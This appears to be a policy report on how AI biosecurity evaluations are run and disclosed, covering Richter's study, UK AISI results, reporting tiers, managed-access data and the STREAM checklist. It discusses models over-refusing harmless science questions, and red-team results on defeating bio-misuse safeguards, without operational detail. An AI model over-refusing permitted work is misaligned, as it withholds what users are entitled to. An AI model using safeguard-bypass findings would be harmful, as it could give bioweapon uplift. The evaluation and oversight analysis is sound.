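Other experts supplied evidence that is easier to examine. The Times obtained transcripts of more than a dozen chatbot conversations, several of them from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. It showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The specialists' review is somewhat like an attestation, since people other than Esvelt have read the text. But the article reports individual reactions instead of ratings on a common scale, and it is unclear whether the specialists saw Relman's conversation.

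The experts also chose conversations that worried them. These show that chatbots can give alarming answers but not how often they do, because a dozen such transcripts could come from fifty attempts or five thousand.

The three companies replied that the chats were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google added that its own biology experts had judged Esvelt's conversations with Gemini harmless and based on public information. SFist's summary of the article attributed the argument about public information to all three companies. In the article, Google makes that argument about Esvelt's chats, and OpenAI makes a similar one only about an unrelated criminal case.

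These replies need to be assessed separately, because the level of detail in an answer affects whether someone could act on it, and the public availability of the information affects uplift. Even if every fact in an answer is public, a model may still help by selecting and organising the facts. Relman's remark about questions he had not thought to ask suggests this kind of help, because a search engine is most useful to people who already know what to look for. The remark is only suggestive, though, and Active Site's laboratory trial, which compared AI with the internet directly, found no clear gain in how many novices finished the core tasks.

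Without the full transcripts, readers have to weigh the word of Google's experts against that of the specialists who were alarmed. Both sides also have interests at stake, since the companies sell the products and the Times, as the article discloses, is suing OpenAI over copyright.

### A study without developer access or a contract

An outside evaluator who has signed no confidentiality agreement is free to name the products tested. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Michael Richter of Binghamton University tested ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark with the same access as any member of the public. He also published links to the conversations behind his main comparisons.

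Richter began with 73 harmless questions from across science and engineering, worded as a novice might ask them. A good answer to each would normally include numbers such as times or temperatures. He scored each answer by how many numbers it contained, which he treated as a measure of "operational intelligence", or practical detail. Of the three models that received all 73 questions, Gemini had the highest count on 78% of them. Muse Spark received only 21 questions and beat Gemini on 13 of them.

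This rule is easy to apply, but it does not measure whether an answer is correct or useful. A wrong temperature counts as much as a right one, a temperature given in both Celsius and Fahrenheit counts twice, and "fifty" written as a word does not count. Longer answers also have more room for numbers, so the ranking may largely reflect how much each model writes. Muse Spark's answers averaged 5,000 characters, Gemini's 3,400, ChatGPT's 2,000 and Claude's 1,700.

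Richter interprets a score of zero as "overmoderation", meaning that a safeguard removed harmless content. ChatGPT scored zero on more than half the questions, but a preference for short text and pictures would explain many of these scores. It included images in 92% of its answers, and Richter noted that the images were often informative even where the text lacked numbers. One of the zeros was for a question about the strength of steel, which a biological safeguard has no obvious reason to block. Claude's refusal to answer three harmless questions, on topics such as storing protein samples, is better evidence of excessive caution.

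A second set contained ten harmless questions and eleven that hinted at bad intent. According to Richter's notes, Gemini failed on eight of the eleven, Muse Spark on six, and ChatGPT and Claude on two each. If Gemini and Claude were equally likely to fail, a gap that large would arise only about 3% of the time, but the gap between Gemini and Muse Spark could easily be chance. Only about four of the eleven questions concerned biology. Richter wrote the questions himself and mentions no second grader, so the results depend on one person's view of which hints a model should have detected.

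The study's claims about weapons come from four longer conversations, all with Gemini, which Richter selected because its capability seemed to have outpaced its safeguards. One of the four substances was not biological. Richter left out Muse Spark because it rejected some prompts over a single word. Testing the product most likely to fail is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it cannot show that Gemini is worse than its competitors.

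Richter then had to prove what he had found without publishing instructions. He opened the conversations next to Gemini's browser assistant and asked it to mark his claims about them true or false. This resembles an attestation, but the check was not independent because one Gemini product was checking evidence about another. The assistant could perhaps confirm that certain statements appeared on the screen, but it was poorly suited to judging whether they were accurate or dangerous, especially as Richter was arguing that Gemini fails to recognise danger. Two specialists who agreed to keep the transcripts secret would have provided much better evidence.

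Lack of developer access limited the study. Without a helpful-only model, Richter could not distinguish what a model did not know from what its safeguards removed. He suspected that ChatGPT's text had lost details after the model generated it, but checking this would require the unfiltered output. He also could not keep the version of each product constant. Anyone can recount the numbers in the published conversations, but anyone repeating the questions may be testing a different system under the same name.

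Most of the study's weaknesses don't come from its reliance on public access. With the same access, Richter could have checked the answers for accuracy, asked each question several times, had a second person grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compared the answers with web search results. Public access also has the advantage of showing what ordinary users get. Readers can check much of Richter's work, though it supports only modest conclusions. They can check almost none of Relman's findings, although he had better access.

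### What the UK AI Security Institute publishes on biology

A government institute can combine the kind of access Relman had with systematic testing. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. It published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

| Subject | Published result | What readers lack |
|---|---|---|
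| Knowledge of biology | Best models up to 60% above experts | The questions and the models' names |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Best models almost 90% above experts, who scored 44% | The questions and the models' names |
| Novices writing a virology protocol | Odds of success 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet | Success rates and number of participants |
| Novices working in a laboratory | Some succeed at hard tasks with AI | Any figures |
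| Safeguards against biological misuse | Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system and over 7 hours for another | The systems' names and the methods |

Like Relman, the UK AI Security Institute gives separate reasons for its two main omissions. It withholds the methods of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and it leaves out the names of models and companies because it wants to show trends, not compare developers. Preventing misuse does not require leaving names out of ordinary capability scores, which SecureBio publishes by model name. The Institute also names models in other work, such as its September 2026 results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks. Anonymity may make companies more willing to provide early access, but the Institute does not give this as a reason.

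Naming the systems matters little in a chart of overall progress, but much more in results about safeguards. The two systems in the table came out six months apart, and the roughly fortyfold increase in effort suggests that at least one developer had made its product much harder to misuse. Customers and legislators cannot tell which developer that was, or whose product took ten minutes. Naming a weak system could attract malicious users, but that risk is much lower once the developer has fixed it, and it was always lower for the stronger system.

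The comparison with experts is also less precise than it seems. "Up to 60%" is relative to the experts' score, so a reader needs that score to know how many questions the models got right. In a shorter post on the same results, the UK AI Security Institute writes that biology PhD holders average 40% to 50% on the biology questions, but a figure caption gives 38%. A 60% lead means a score of about 61% if the baseline is 38%, and 80% if it is 50%. The chart uses 38%, so about 61% is probably right.

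The baseline group included people with experience that the Institute considered equivalent to a doctorate, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with a policy background may know little about the laboratory techniques that some questions cover. The Institute does not say how many such people were in the group, but if there were many, the experts' average would be lower and the models' lead would look larger.

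Even careful readers can misread the result for novices because it leaves out the internet group's success rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", but the published figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, as in the Scale AI trial. How much more likely AI made success depends on the missing rate. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times higher would mean 34% with AI, or 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If 40% had, the figure with AI would be 76%, less than twice the internet group's rate.

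Readers can recover something about the size of the study from its 95% confidence interval, which runs from 2.8 to 7.9. In a simple comparison of two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the successes and failures with AI, and c and d are those without it. The published interval implies a standard error of about (ln 7.9 − ln 2.8) / 3.92 ≈ 0.26. No combination of successes and failures with an odds ratio of 4.7 gives an error that small with fewer than about 260 protocols in total. The study was therefore probably much larger than most uplift trials, unless each person wrote several protocols or the Institute used a more complex analysis. Publishing the four counts would settle the matter without revealing any biology.

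Success in this study meant writing a feasible protocol, not carrying it out. When models write protocols by themselves, the Institute uses language models to grade the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It has confirmed only selected protocols in a laboratory. Transformer's statement that the Institute tested the capability "in a real-world wet lab" could lead readers to think that the novices did the laboratory work.

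The Institute has also studied novices in laboratories, but it has published much less about that work. It reports that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a language model and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Persistent people might both ask more questions and do better work, so this pattern does not show that the model caused their success. The report gives no result for a comparison group. Active Site published enough for outsiders to recalculate its main result, so its trial deserves more weight on this question until the Institute releases its figures, which it says it hopes to do.

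The AI Security Institute discloses that it often cannot give models further training and does not always build special software to bring out their abilities, so its tests may underestimate what models can do. It also reports where models fall short. For example, they could find the parts for a DNA design task but struggled to complete the design. These disclosures make it less likely that the Institute selected only alarming results, although outsiders cannot rule this out.

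The report omits some of the most relevant findings. The Institute tests models against developers' own risk thresholds, which bear directly on release decisions, but it lists this work among what it left out of the report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that findings from the Institute's evaluations also inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. The factsheet presents the report as an authoritative picture of what leading systems can and cannot do. This is too strong, because the Institute itself warns that it may have underestimated these systems' capabilities.

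### Government testing in the United States

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than the difference between these two figures, but still large.

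Funding affects what an institute can show the public. Private test questions, expert baselines and laboratory checks are expensive. An institute that cannot afford them has to rely more on tests from developers or non-profits, so its results are less of a second opinion.

Disclosure varies widely in other parts of the US government. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues named the model in their pilot, described the task and reported how many people completed each stage. They could publish these details because the procedure was common and harmless. By contrast, a 2024 presidential memorandum called for classified evaluations. Los Alamos is not part of the Center, so its openness is not evidence of how the Center would report a test of more hazardous capabilities.

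### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, supported by two of the companies whose models the UK institute evaluates. The lab is to receive £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from the companies, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* quotes the same announcement and gives matching figures.

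The companies' contributions are mostly in kind. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the credits can be spent on using the companies' own models. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but makes a weaker promise about access to its models, which it "will look to provide".

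The Lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. These do not include testing AI models, so the Lab is not yet an external evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute will continue that testing, with an additional £120 million from the same funding package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. However, the Lab's research is also meant to address biological risks that AI makes possible, and the Lab could easily move from studying those risks to judging how much particular models contribute to them.

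If it did, its funding would be a problem. The companies are providing up to two-thirds of the announced resources, and a lab that builds its research around their credits could not easily replace those credits. It might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed OpenAI or Anthropic, even if neither company complained. Credits also encourage researchers to use the donors' models over others, which could leave competing models less well understood. SecureBio has rules against payments that depend on its results, whereas the government's description of the Lab contains no rules on conflicts of interest.

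Personal connections add to the concern. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic, previously the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, praising the government's foresight in opening the Lab. His move is a reason to want the terms of the arrangement in writing, though it is not evidence of improper influence.

The case for the arrangement is that serious work in this area needs access only developers can give. Publicly available models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, including some that a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask. Richter's study shows how little an outsider can learn about a model's full capability from the public version. A developer's technical support can also improve elicitation, and using the best models at scale is expensive. With two companies providing credits and a third possibly providing access,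 the Lab would depend less on any one of them. Its £100 million of public money could pay for staff and laboratories even if a company withdrew.

This is a good argument for access but a weaker one for donated credits. A developer can give researchers special access and still charge for use, and the government could pay with public money. Donated credits save the taxpayer money, but the gift is smaller than its face value if the credits cost the companies less to supply than their list price. The saving may well justify depending on the companies for work on vaccines, because other scientists can test a vaccine without asking OpenAI or Anthropic. It is much harder for others to verify a judgement about whether those companies' models are dangerous.

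The government describes the Lab as an independent non-profit and promises a scientific advisory committee, with details to follow. Neither the Lab's status nor the committee guarantees that its researchers could publish an unwelcome result. That depends on whether the companies can review or delay publications or withdraw their credits early, and whether researchers may use the credits to look for faults in the companies' models. The announcement does not address these points. The government could publish the relevant terms of its agreements without creating an information hazard, and should do so before the Lab evaluates any supporting company's model.

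## What evaluators withhold: three reporting tiers and a dataset for vetted researchers

Biologists had to decide how to publish hazardous results long before anyone tested chatbots for dangerous knowledge. The best-known dispute began in 2011, when two teams wrote papers about making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States submitted to *Nature*.

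In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board only advises the government and could not enforce this. The editor of *Science* made his response depend on a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them, since some needed them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

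Nobody found a workable way to share the details with only some researchers. Someone would have had to hold the details, decide which influenza researchers could see them, and stop those researchers from passing them on. Export control and freedom of information laws made this harder. The Dutch government, for example, required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication. The US board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, and both had appeared by the end of June.

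This outcome does not show that the details were harmless, because the revised papers had clarified the results and a third of the board still objected to one of them. The more useful lesson is that if no one has arranged in advance who will hold the sensitive part of a study and who may see it, editors have to choose between printing everything and printing claims that other scientists cannot check. The board also stepped in late, three months after Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The dispute then made both papers famous, which is the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom described.

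### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI evaluators can settle such questions earlier, because they know before a test begins that its results may be sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from a biological evaluation into three tiers. The right tier for some items depends on what the evaluation finds.

| Tier | Items that can move with the result | Other items |
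|---|---|---|
| Public | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, participants' background, limitations, methods and results of public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation details | In-depth methods |
| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model | Training data, private datasets |

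A trusted network might include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Private information goes only to those who need it to manage the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency.

The public tier is fairly broad. It includes a study's statistical power and its participants' scores, because the Forum thinks publishing these would probably not add to the risk. By that standard, the UK AI Security Institute could publish the success rates missing from its study of novices.

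The scheme also reflects its origin in a group of AI developers. The Forum introduces the tiers as preliminary thinking across its members, although its conclusion refers to an emerging expert consensus. The public tier does not require evaluators to disclose who paid for their work or what ties they have to the developer. The Forum also gives both the risk of misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons for keeping training data private.

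Another problem with the middle tier is that the Forum does not explain who qualifies for a trusted network or how to join one. It names itself as an example of such a network, so a biologist who doubts a developer's finding might have to ask an association of developers for the evidence.

Some of the restrictions seem stricter than necessary. The Forum recommends that the detailed methods of uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private. Yet Active Site, whose laboratory trial the Forum helped fund, published its analysis plan and code, and its advisory board judged the results safe to release.

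### The disagreement over elicitation

The Frontier Model Forum records its clearest disagreement in two footnotes about "model enhancements", its term for elicitation methods. Many experts wanted evaluators to publish details of these methods, but there was not enough agreement to include them in the public tier.

Without knowing how hard an evaluator tried, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. But a description of how to get the best biological work out of a model could help someone who wants to misuse it. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators publish either the number of hours they spent on elicitation or general principles, such as whether the model had tools.

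Reporting the hours is useful because a reader should treat a negative result after three hours very differently from one after three hundred. But hours are a poor measure of the quality of the work, since three hundred hours of small changes to a prompt may bring out less capability than a day spent connecting the model to the right software.

The danger of publishing elicitation details also depends on whether the methods worked. A full description of successful methods would be closer to a set of instructions. If an evaluator tried everything it could think of and the model still failed, a malicious reader would learn mainly what does not help, while other evaluators could point out what the team had missed. The case for publishing the details is therefore strongest when the evaluator reports that a model cannot do something, which is also when readers need them most.

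The Forum resolved the disagreement with a precautionary approach that matters beyond elicitation. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create a hazard, so it stays restricted when experts disagree. Anyone who wants more disclosure must persuade the doubters, some of whom may work for the companies under evaluation.

### When disclosure depends on the result

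Eight of the scheme's 18 items can change tier depending on the result. Footnotes extend this to two more items: the precise field of biology and the description of the participants. If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only a general statement, such as the level of risk.

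This is sensible for any single evaluation. Across many evaluations, however, it determines which mistakes outsiders are able to find.

Suppose evaluators test ten models for dangerous capabilities. They find none in six of the models, and publish their methods, example tasks and analysis. They find a dangerous capability in the other four, and for each publish only one line giving the risk level. Two of the reassuring findings are wrong because the evaluators mistook refusals for ignorance, and two of the worrying findings are wrong because faulty scoring gave the models credit for bad answers. Careful outsiders could discover the two mistaken reassurances from the published details, but they couldn't discover the two false alarms from the risk levels alone.

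Before outsiders check it, the public record lists four models as dangerous. Only two of them are, and the record misses two other dangerous models, so its total is right but it is wrong about four models. Outsiders then correct the mistakes they can see, which are the two missed models. The record is now wrong about only two models, but it lists six as dangerous when there are four. Outside scrutiny has made the record more accurate about individual models but less accurate about how common dangerous models are.

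Readers could also wrongly conclude that evaluators are more reliable when they report worrying results. Nobody could check the worrying reports for mistakes, so readers would know of serious mistakes in a third of the reassuring reports and in none of the worrying ones.

Result-dependent disclosure does not reliably err on the side of caution, because hidden mistakes can also make a worrying finding too mild. An evaluator might rate a model one level too low, and a one-line report would hide that error just as it would hide a false alarm.

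Defenders of the rule can reply that reassuring findings deserve more scrutiny because developers use them to justify releasing a model. The Forum reports that some experts want greater transparency for "inability safety claims" (claims that a model lacks a certain capability) when developers use them to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A false reassurance could lead a developer to release a dangerous model to the public, while a false alarm leads to safeguards that the developer can later relax. The difference is greatest for models that anyone can download because, as Zhang points out, their developers cannot monitor their use, restore safeguards that users have removed, or take the models back.

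These are strong reasons to publish reassuring evaluations in detail, but they do not justify publishing worrying ones in a single line. Scrutinizing reassuring claims more closely does not require scrutinizing worrying ones less. Worrying findings also affect people other than the developer, because they can lead companies to refuse biologists' legitimate questions, and legislators may cite them when writing laws.

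The experts also argue that disclosure is safer when the evaluator has already established that the capability is absent. This assumes that the evaluator is right, which outside review is supposed to test. In the imagined example, two of the six detailed reports describe models that do have the dangerous capability. Their evaluators would have published the tasks and methods, mistakenly believing that these posed little risk.

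The imbalance may grow as models improve. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold may soon be difficult or impossible. If only two of the ten evaluations ended in a clear finding of inability, the other eight could be reduced to a line each, and outsiders would be able to check less as models became more capable.

The Forum's recommendations on naming models are also hard to apply together when a public model has an unrepaired weakness. The Forum recommends identifying models that are already public, partly so that outside security experts can help fix them. Elsewhere, it advises against publishing which model was tested if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

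The Forum suggests disclosing the weakness itself more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent. But it could expose a downloadable model whose old copies are still in use, so an evaluator would need to check whether the danger had passed.

### What government institutes recommend

In a post of July 8, 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute started from the opposite presumption, that evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default and withhold material only for a specific reason. Under this rule, the experts who wanted secrecy in the disagreement about elicitation would have had to justify it.

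The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives three reasons for withholding material. A dataset may contain safety-critical information, the results of adversarial testing may help malicious users, and publishing test questions may allow future models to train on them. It recommends that evaluators who cannot release a dataset instead explain how they created and validated it, describe its contents in general terms and, where possible, provide artificial examples.

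These reasons depend more on the kind of material than on the result. In the ten imagined evaluations, the questions might stay secret every time, but readers would always get an account of the methods. Outsiders could then look for weaknesses in the four worrying evaluations, although they might not be able to prove that the scoring was faulty without seeing the answers.

Unlike the Forum's public tier, the Canadian minimum also says evaluators should disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish the settings of the system they tested as well as its name. The institute also wants almost all evaluations to include a confidence interval that reflects the choice of questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might be expected to score between 74% and 89% on similar ones. Publishing that range reveals no biology, and readers would learn more from it than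 from the run-to-run margins in SecureBio's reports.

Evaluators could also help by separating hazardous questions from those they keep secret only to prevent training on them. Once an evaluator stops using a test, it has little reason to withhold the second kind and can publish them, but hazardous questions may have to stay secret much longer. An evaluator who gives both reasons for withholding a dataset should therefore specify which questions each reason covers.

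The Canadian position is less developed on who should see the withheld material. Much like the Forum, the institute distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments and evaluation networks, and the system's developer. It says recipients of hazardous data should have a legitimate need for it and pass careful vetting, but it does not specify who would vet them or what applicants could do if refused.

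Even governments may not want to share everything with one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share certain categories of information with the international network of institutes, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Both countries host leading AI companies, so their institutes have access that most members lack. Members of a "trusted network" may therefore be trusted to different degrees, and a finding shared with the network may omit details that a particular member needs to assess it.

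The network has not adopted the Canadian position as a common rule. The post belongs to a series in which individual institutes discuss open questions, and members' practices vary. For example, the UK institute's December 2025 report omitted model names, which the Canadian minimum would include.

The network's joint guidance, completed in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul, does little to fill the gap. NAAIMES limited the document to automated tests of language models, leaving out uplift studies, expert assessments, attempts to defeat safeguards and tests of AI agents, which make up much of the evidence in biology. It also excluded the interpretation of results. Where the guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private, it does so to prevent training on them, and it does not develop a separate policy for hazardous material. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International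 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

Two of the network's technical recommendations would nevertheless make restricted evidence easier to check. Evaluators should keep complete logs of their prompts, the model's answers and any automated grader's scores, together with the model version and settings. An independent reviewer could use these logs to look for mistakes even after the developer had withdrawn the model.

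The other recommendation is preregistration, which NAAIMES defines unusually broadly. Before a team gains access to a model, it should write and approve the experiments and draft the report of the results. A draft with blanks for the numbers would show which methods, baselines and examples the team intended to publish whatever the outcome. The team could still remove something if the test revealed an unexpected danger, but it would have to explain the departure from its plan. Readers could then see when the results had affected what was disclosed, though preregistration would not eliminate the practice.

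### A study whose data only vetted researchers can see

None of these schemes gives outsiders a place to apply to see withheld evidence, but a study published in *Science* in October 2025 did. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and eleven co-authors found that AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders, and that updates made the software much better at catching them, according to the team's summary, *The Paraphrase Project*.

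The team kept the work confidential while it developed the updates, and informed the wider industry in about July 2024. It then had to decide what to tell other scientists. Some of the experts and officials it consulted wanted complete openness so that researchers could build on the work, while others wanted restraint.

The study ran into the same problem in peer review as the H5N1 papers. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the study's leaders, recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. The team then proposed to share those details through managed access, and the journal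 agreed.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, stores the restricted material and runs the application process for access to it. If IBBIS can no longer do this, another trusted organisation is to take over, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

The team sorted the material by how much it might help someone with bad intentions. The least sensitive of the three restricted tiers contains the protein designs. The next adds whether the screening software caught each design, and the most sensitive contains the team's software. A researcher who needs only the designs can apply for those alone.

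**Who may apply.** Researchers must give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the data. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, who also co-wrote the study, said in the podcast that people without a recognisable institution can apply if they have a good explanation. This matters because independent researchers may be among the people most willing to challenge a large company's work.

A committee of biosecurity experts reviews requests for access, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian described the approach as looking for reasons to exclude someone, with the expectation that most people with a legitimate purpose should get in. Applicants who are refused receive the reasons and can reply.

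Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the storage and sharing of the data permanently, though its account of the gift doesn't state the amount. Permanent funding helps ensure that someone can still answer applications years after a study's authors have moved on, a problem that defeats many such schemes. The arrangement is hard to copy, because a university laboratory or a small evaluator is unlikely to be able to endow an archive for each sensitive study.

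The arrangement allows the data to be declassified once the risks have subsided. Microsoft gives no date for reviewing the restrictions and no test for when the risk is low enough, so the data could remain restricted simply because nobody raises the question.

Microsoft's account and the podcast, both from around the time of publication, don't give the number of applications, approvals or refusals for access to the data. Alexanian spoke of piloting the process and said that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with others who held sensitive data. This shows interest in the approach, but not that an outside researcher has used the data to confirm or correct the study.

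The scheme seems to have increased what the public can read. Alexanian noted that the final paper includes a good deal of information that the team had left out of its preliminary version in December 2024. The team had asked how much each item would help someone intending harm, beyond what was already available, and found that it could publish more than it had first thought. Because the most sensitive material could be stored securely, the team had less reason to withhold everything related to it.

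The weakest part of the arrangement is that IBBIS, which controls access to the data, is connected to the study. It employs one of the authors, and its work on the data depends on funding from the company that led the research. A scientist who suspects a mistake must therefore ask an author's employer for the evidence. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would refuse a critic, and its practice of giving reasons for each refusal is a useful protection. But a rejected applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS, and an independent person would be better placed to judge it.

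The US National Institutes of Health uses committees of its own staff to control access to human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that these committees can take months to decide, that scientists have complained that some decisions appear arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The paper recommends that governments controlling access to hazardous biological data guarantee fast responses and allow appeals to a neutral arbiter. A private archive could adopt both rules. It could also publish yearly totals of applications, decisions and waiting times without revealing anything hazardous.

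### Using managed access for evaluations of AI models

Similar arrangements are spreading to AI evaluation and AI tools. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes SecureBio's test of what models refuse, requires extra vetting before biosecurity researchers can see the prompts about the most dangerous information. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies managed access to the tools themselves. Access to a tool lets a researcher use a capability, whereas access to the evidence from an evaluation lets them check claims about that capability, so a developer might reasonably grant one and not the other.

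The arrangement in *Science* would need changes to work for tests of language models. Wittmann said in the podcast that the first fixes took a week or two, but deciding what to publish took from a year and a half to nearly two years. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5 before the model's release. An evaluator on that schedule needs an archive with rules already in place, so it can deposit its evidence without negotiating each case.

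Sharing test questions also risks contamination, which sharing the protein data did not, and each additional reader increases the risk. An archive could reduce it by letting researchers inspect questions on its own computers without taking copies, or by showing each reviewer only a random sample. A sample of 50 questions would miss many individual mistakes, but if one answer in ten were wrong, it would probably reveal the problem, since the chance of it containing no errors would be only about 0.5%.

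For the four worrying evaluations in the earlier example, such an archive would be a middle option between publishing everything and publishing a single line. The evaluators could deposit their questions, answers and logs, and independent reviewers could check for faulty scoring. The public would need only the reviewers' conclusion about whether each finding held up.

The agreement that reviewers sign would have to allow this. Microsoft presents its arrangement as a way for others to replicate and extend the study, but does not say what an approved researcher may publish under the non-disclosure terms. Those terms should protect the hazardous data but guarantee reviewers the right to announce that a result is wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer could discover one of the two false alarms and be unable to tell anyone outside the archive.

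## The STREAM reporting checklist and what it found in three model reports

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers cover what evaluators may withhold. The STREAM reporting standard, published in August 2025 in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, lists what readers need to judge a test. Two months later, Reed and colleagues used it to grade the biological and chemical parts of model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found large gaps in all three.

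### How the checklist works

STREAM grew out of a checklist that one of its authors, Luca Righetti, wrote in 2024 for analysing reports of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Righetti works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. STREAM's three lead authors each expanded his checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Five people also tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

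Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups, but they cannot normally all apply to the same test.

| Group | Main contents | Criteria | Usual maximum for one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Threat model, meaning of scores, example question | 3 | 3 |
| Test construction and grading | Number of questions, answer format, answer key, graders | 9 | 6 |
| Model elicitation | Version, safeguards, prompts and tools | 3 | 3 |
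| Model performance | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline performance | Human scores or another comparison | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretation of results | Conclusions, what would have changed them, disagreements | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 28 | 23 |

Three of the grading criteria apply when people mark the answers, and three others when a language model does. Three of the baseline criteria are for tests with a human baseline, and two are for tests without one. This probably explains why Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria in total, a number their paper does not explain. By the same arithmetic, 19 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, which is the number they give for two of Google DeepMind's tests. The exception is one of OpenAI's open-ended tests, for which they list 20 applicable criteria when there should be at least 22.

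Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report scores 0.5 if it meets all the minimum requirements, 1 if it also meets all or most of the further ones, and 0 otherwise. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error, and full credit also requires the number of times the evaluator ran the test. A report that gives the number of runs but no margin of error therefore scores 0.

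STREAM considers a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. This standard is stricter than necessary. One criterion requires a prediction of how the model will perform in the following months, which readers don't need in order to check a test. A missing example question matters much more, yet it lowers the score by the same one point. Readers therefore learn more from a list of a report's gaps than from its total score.

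Information counts only if it is in the model report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark describes the human experts but the developer's report leaves them out, the report fails the criterion. Readers could look up the paper, but only the developer can tell them whether its baseline still applies, because developers often use their own versions of published tests, as OpenAI did with the Virology Capabilities Test.

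### What a score can rule in or rule out

Under STREAM, a report must first define the threat a test addresses by stating who might cause harm, whether the concern is known or novel agents, and which AI capabilities would help. For full credit, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and where it differs from real conditions. One of the standard's invented examples concerns a small group whose members have no more than an undergraduate science degree. It states that a laboratory troubleshooting test is relevant because specialised techniques are a major barrier for such people, and that the test leaves out pathogens that have been used as weapons.

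The next criterion requires a report to state whether a test could provide evidence that a model has or lacks a capability of concern. A "rule-in" threshold is a score above which the evaluator is confident that the model has the capability, and a "rule-out" threshold is a score below which the evaluator is confident that it doesn't. For full credit, the report must give the thresholds, justify them and disclose whether the evaluator chose them before or after running the test.

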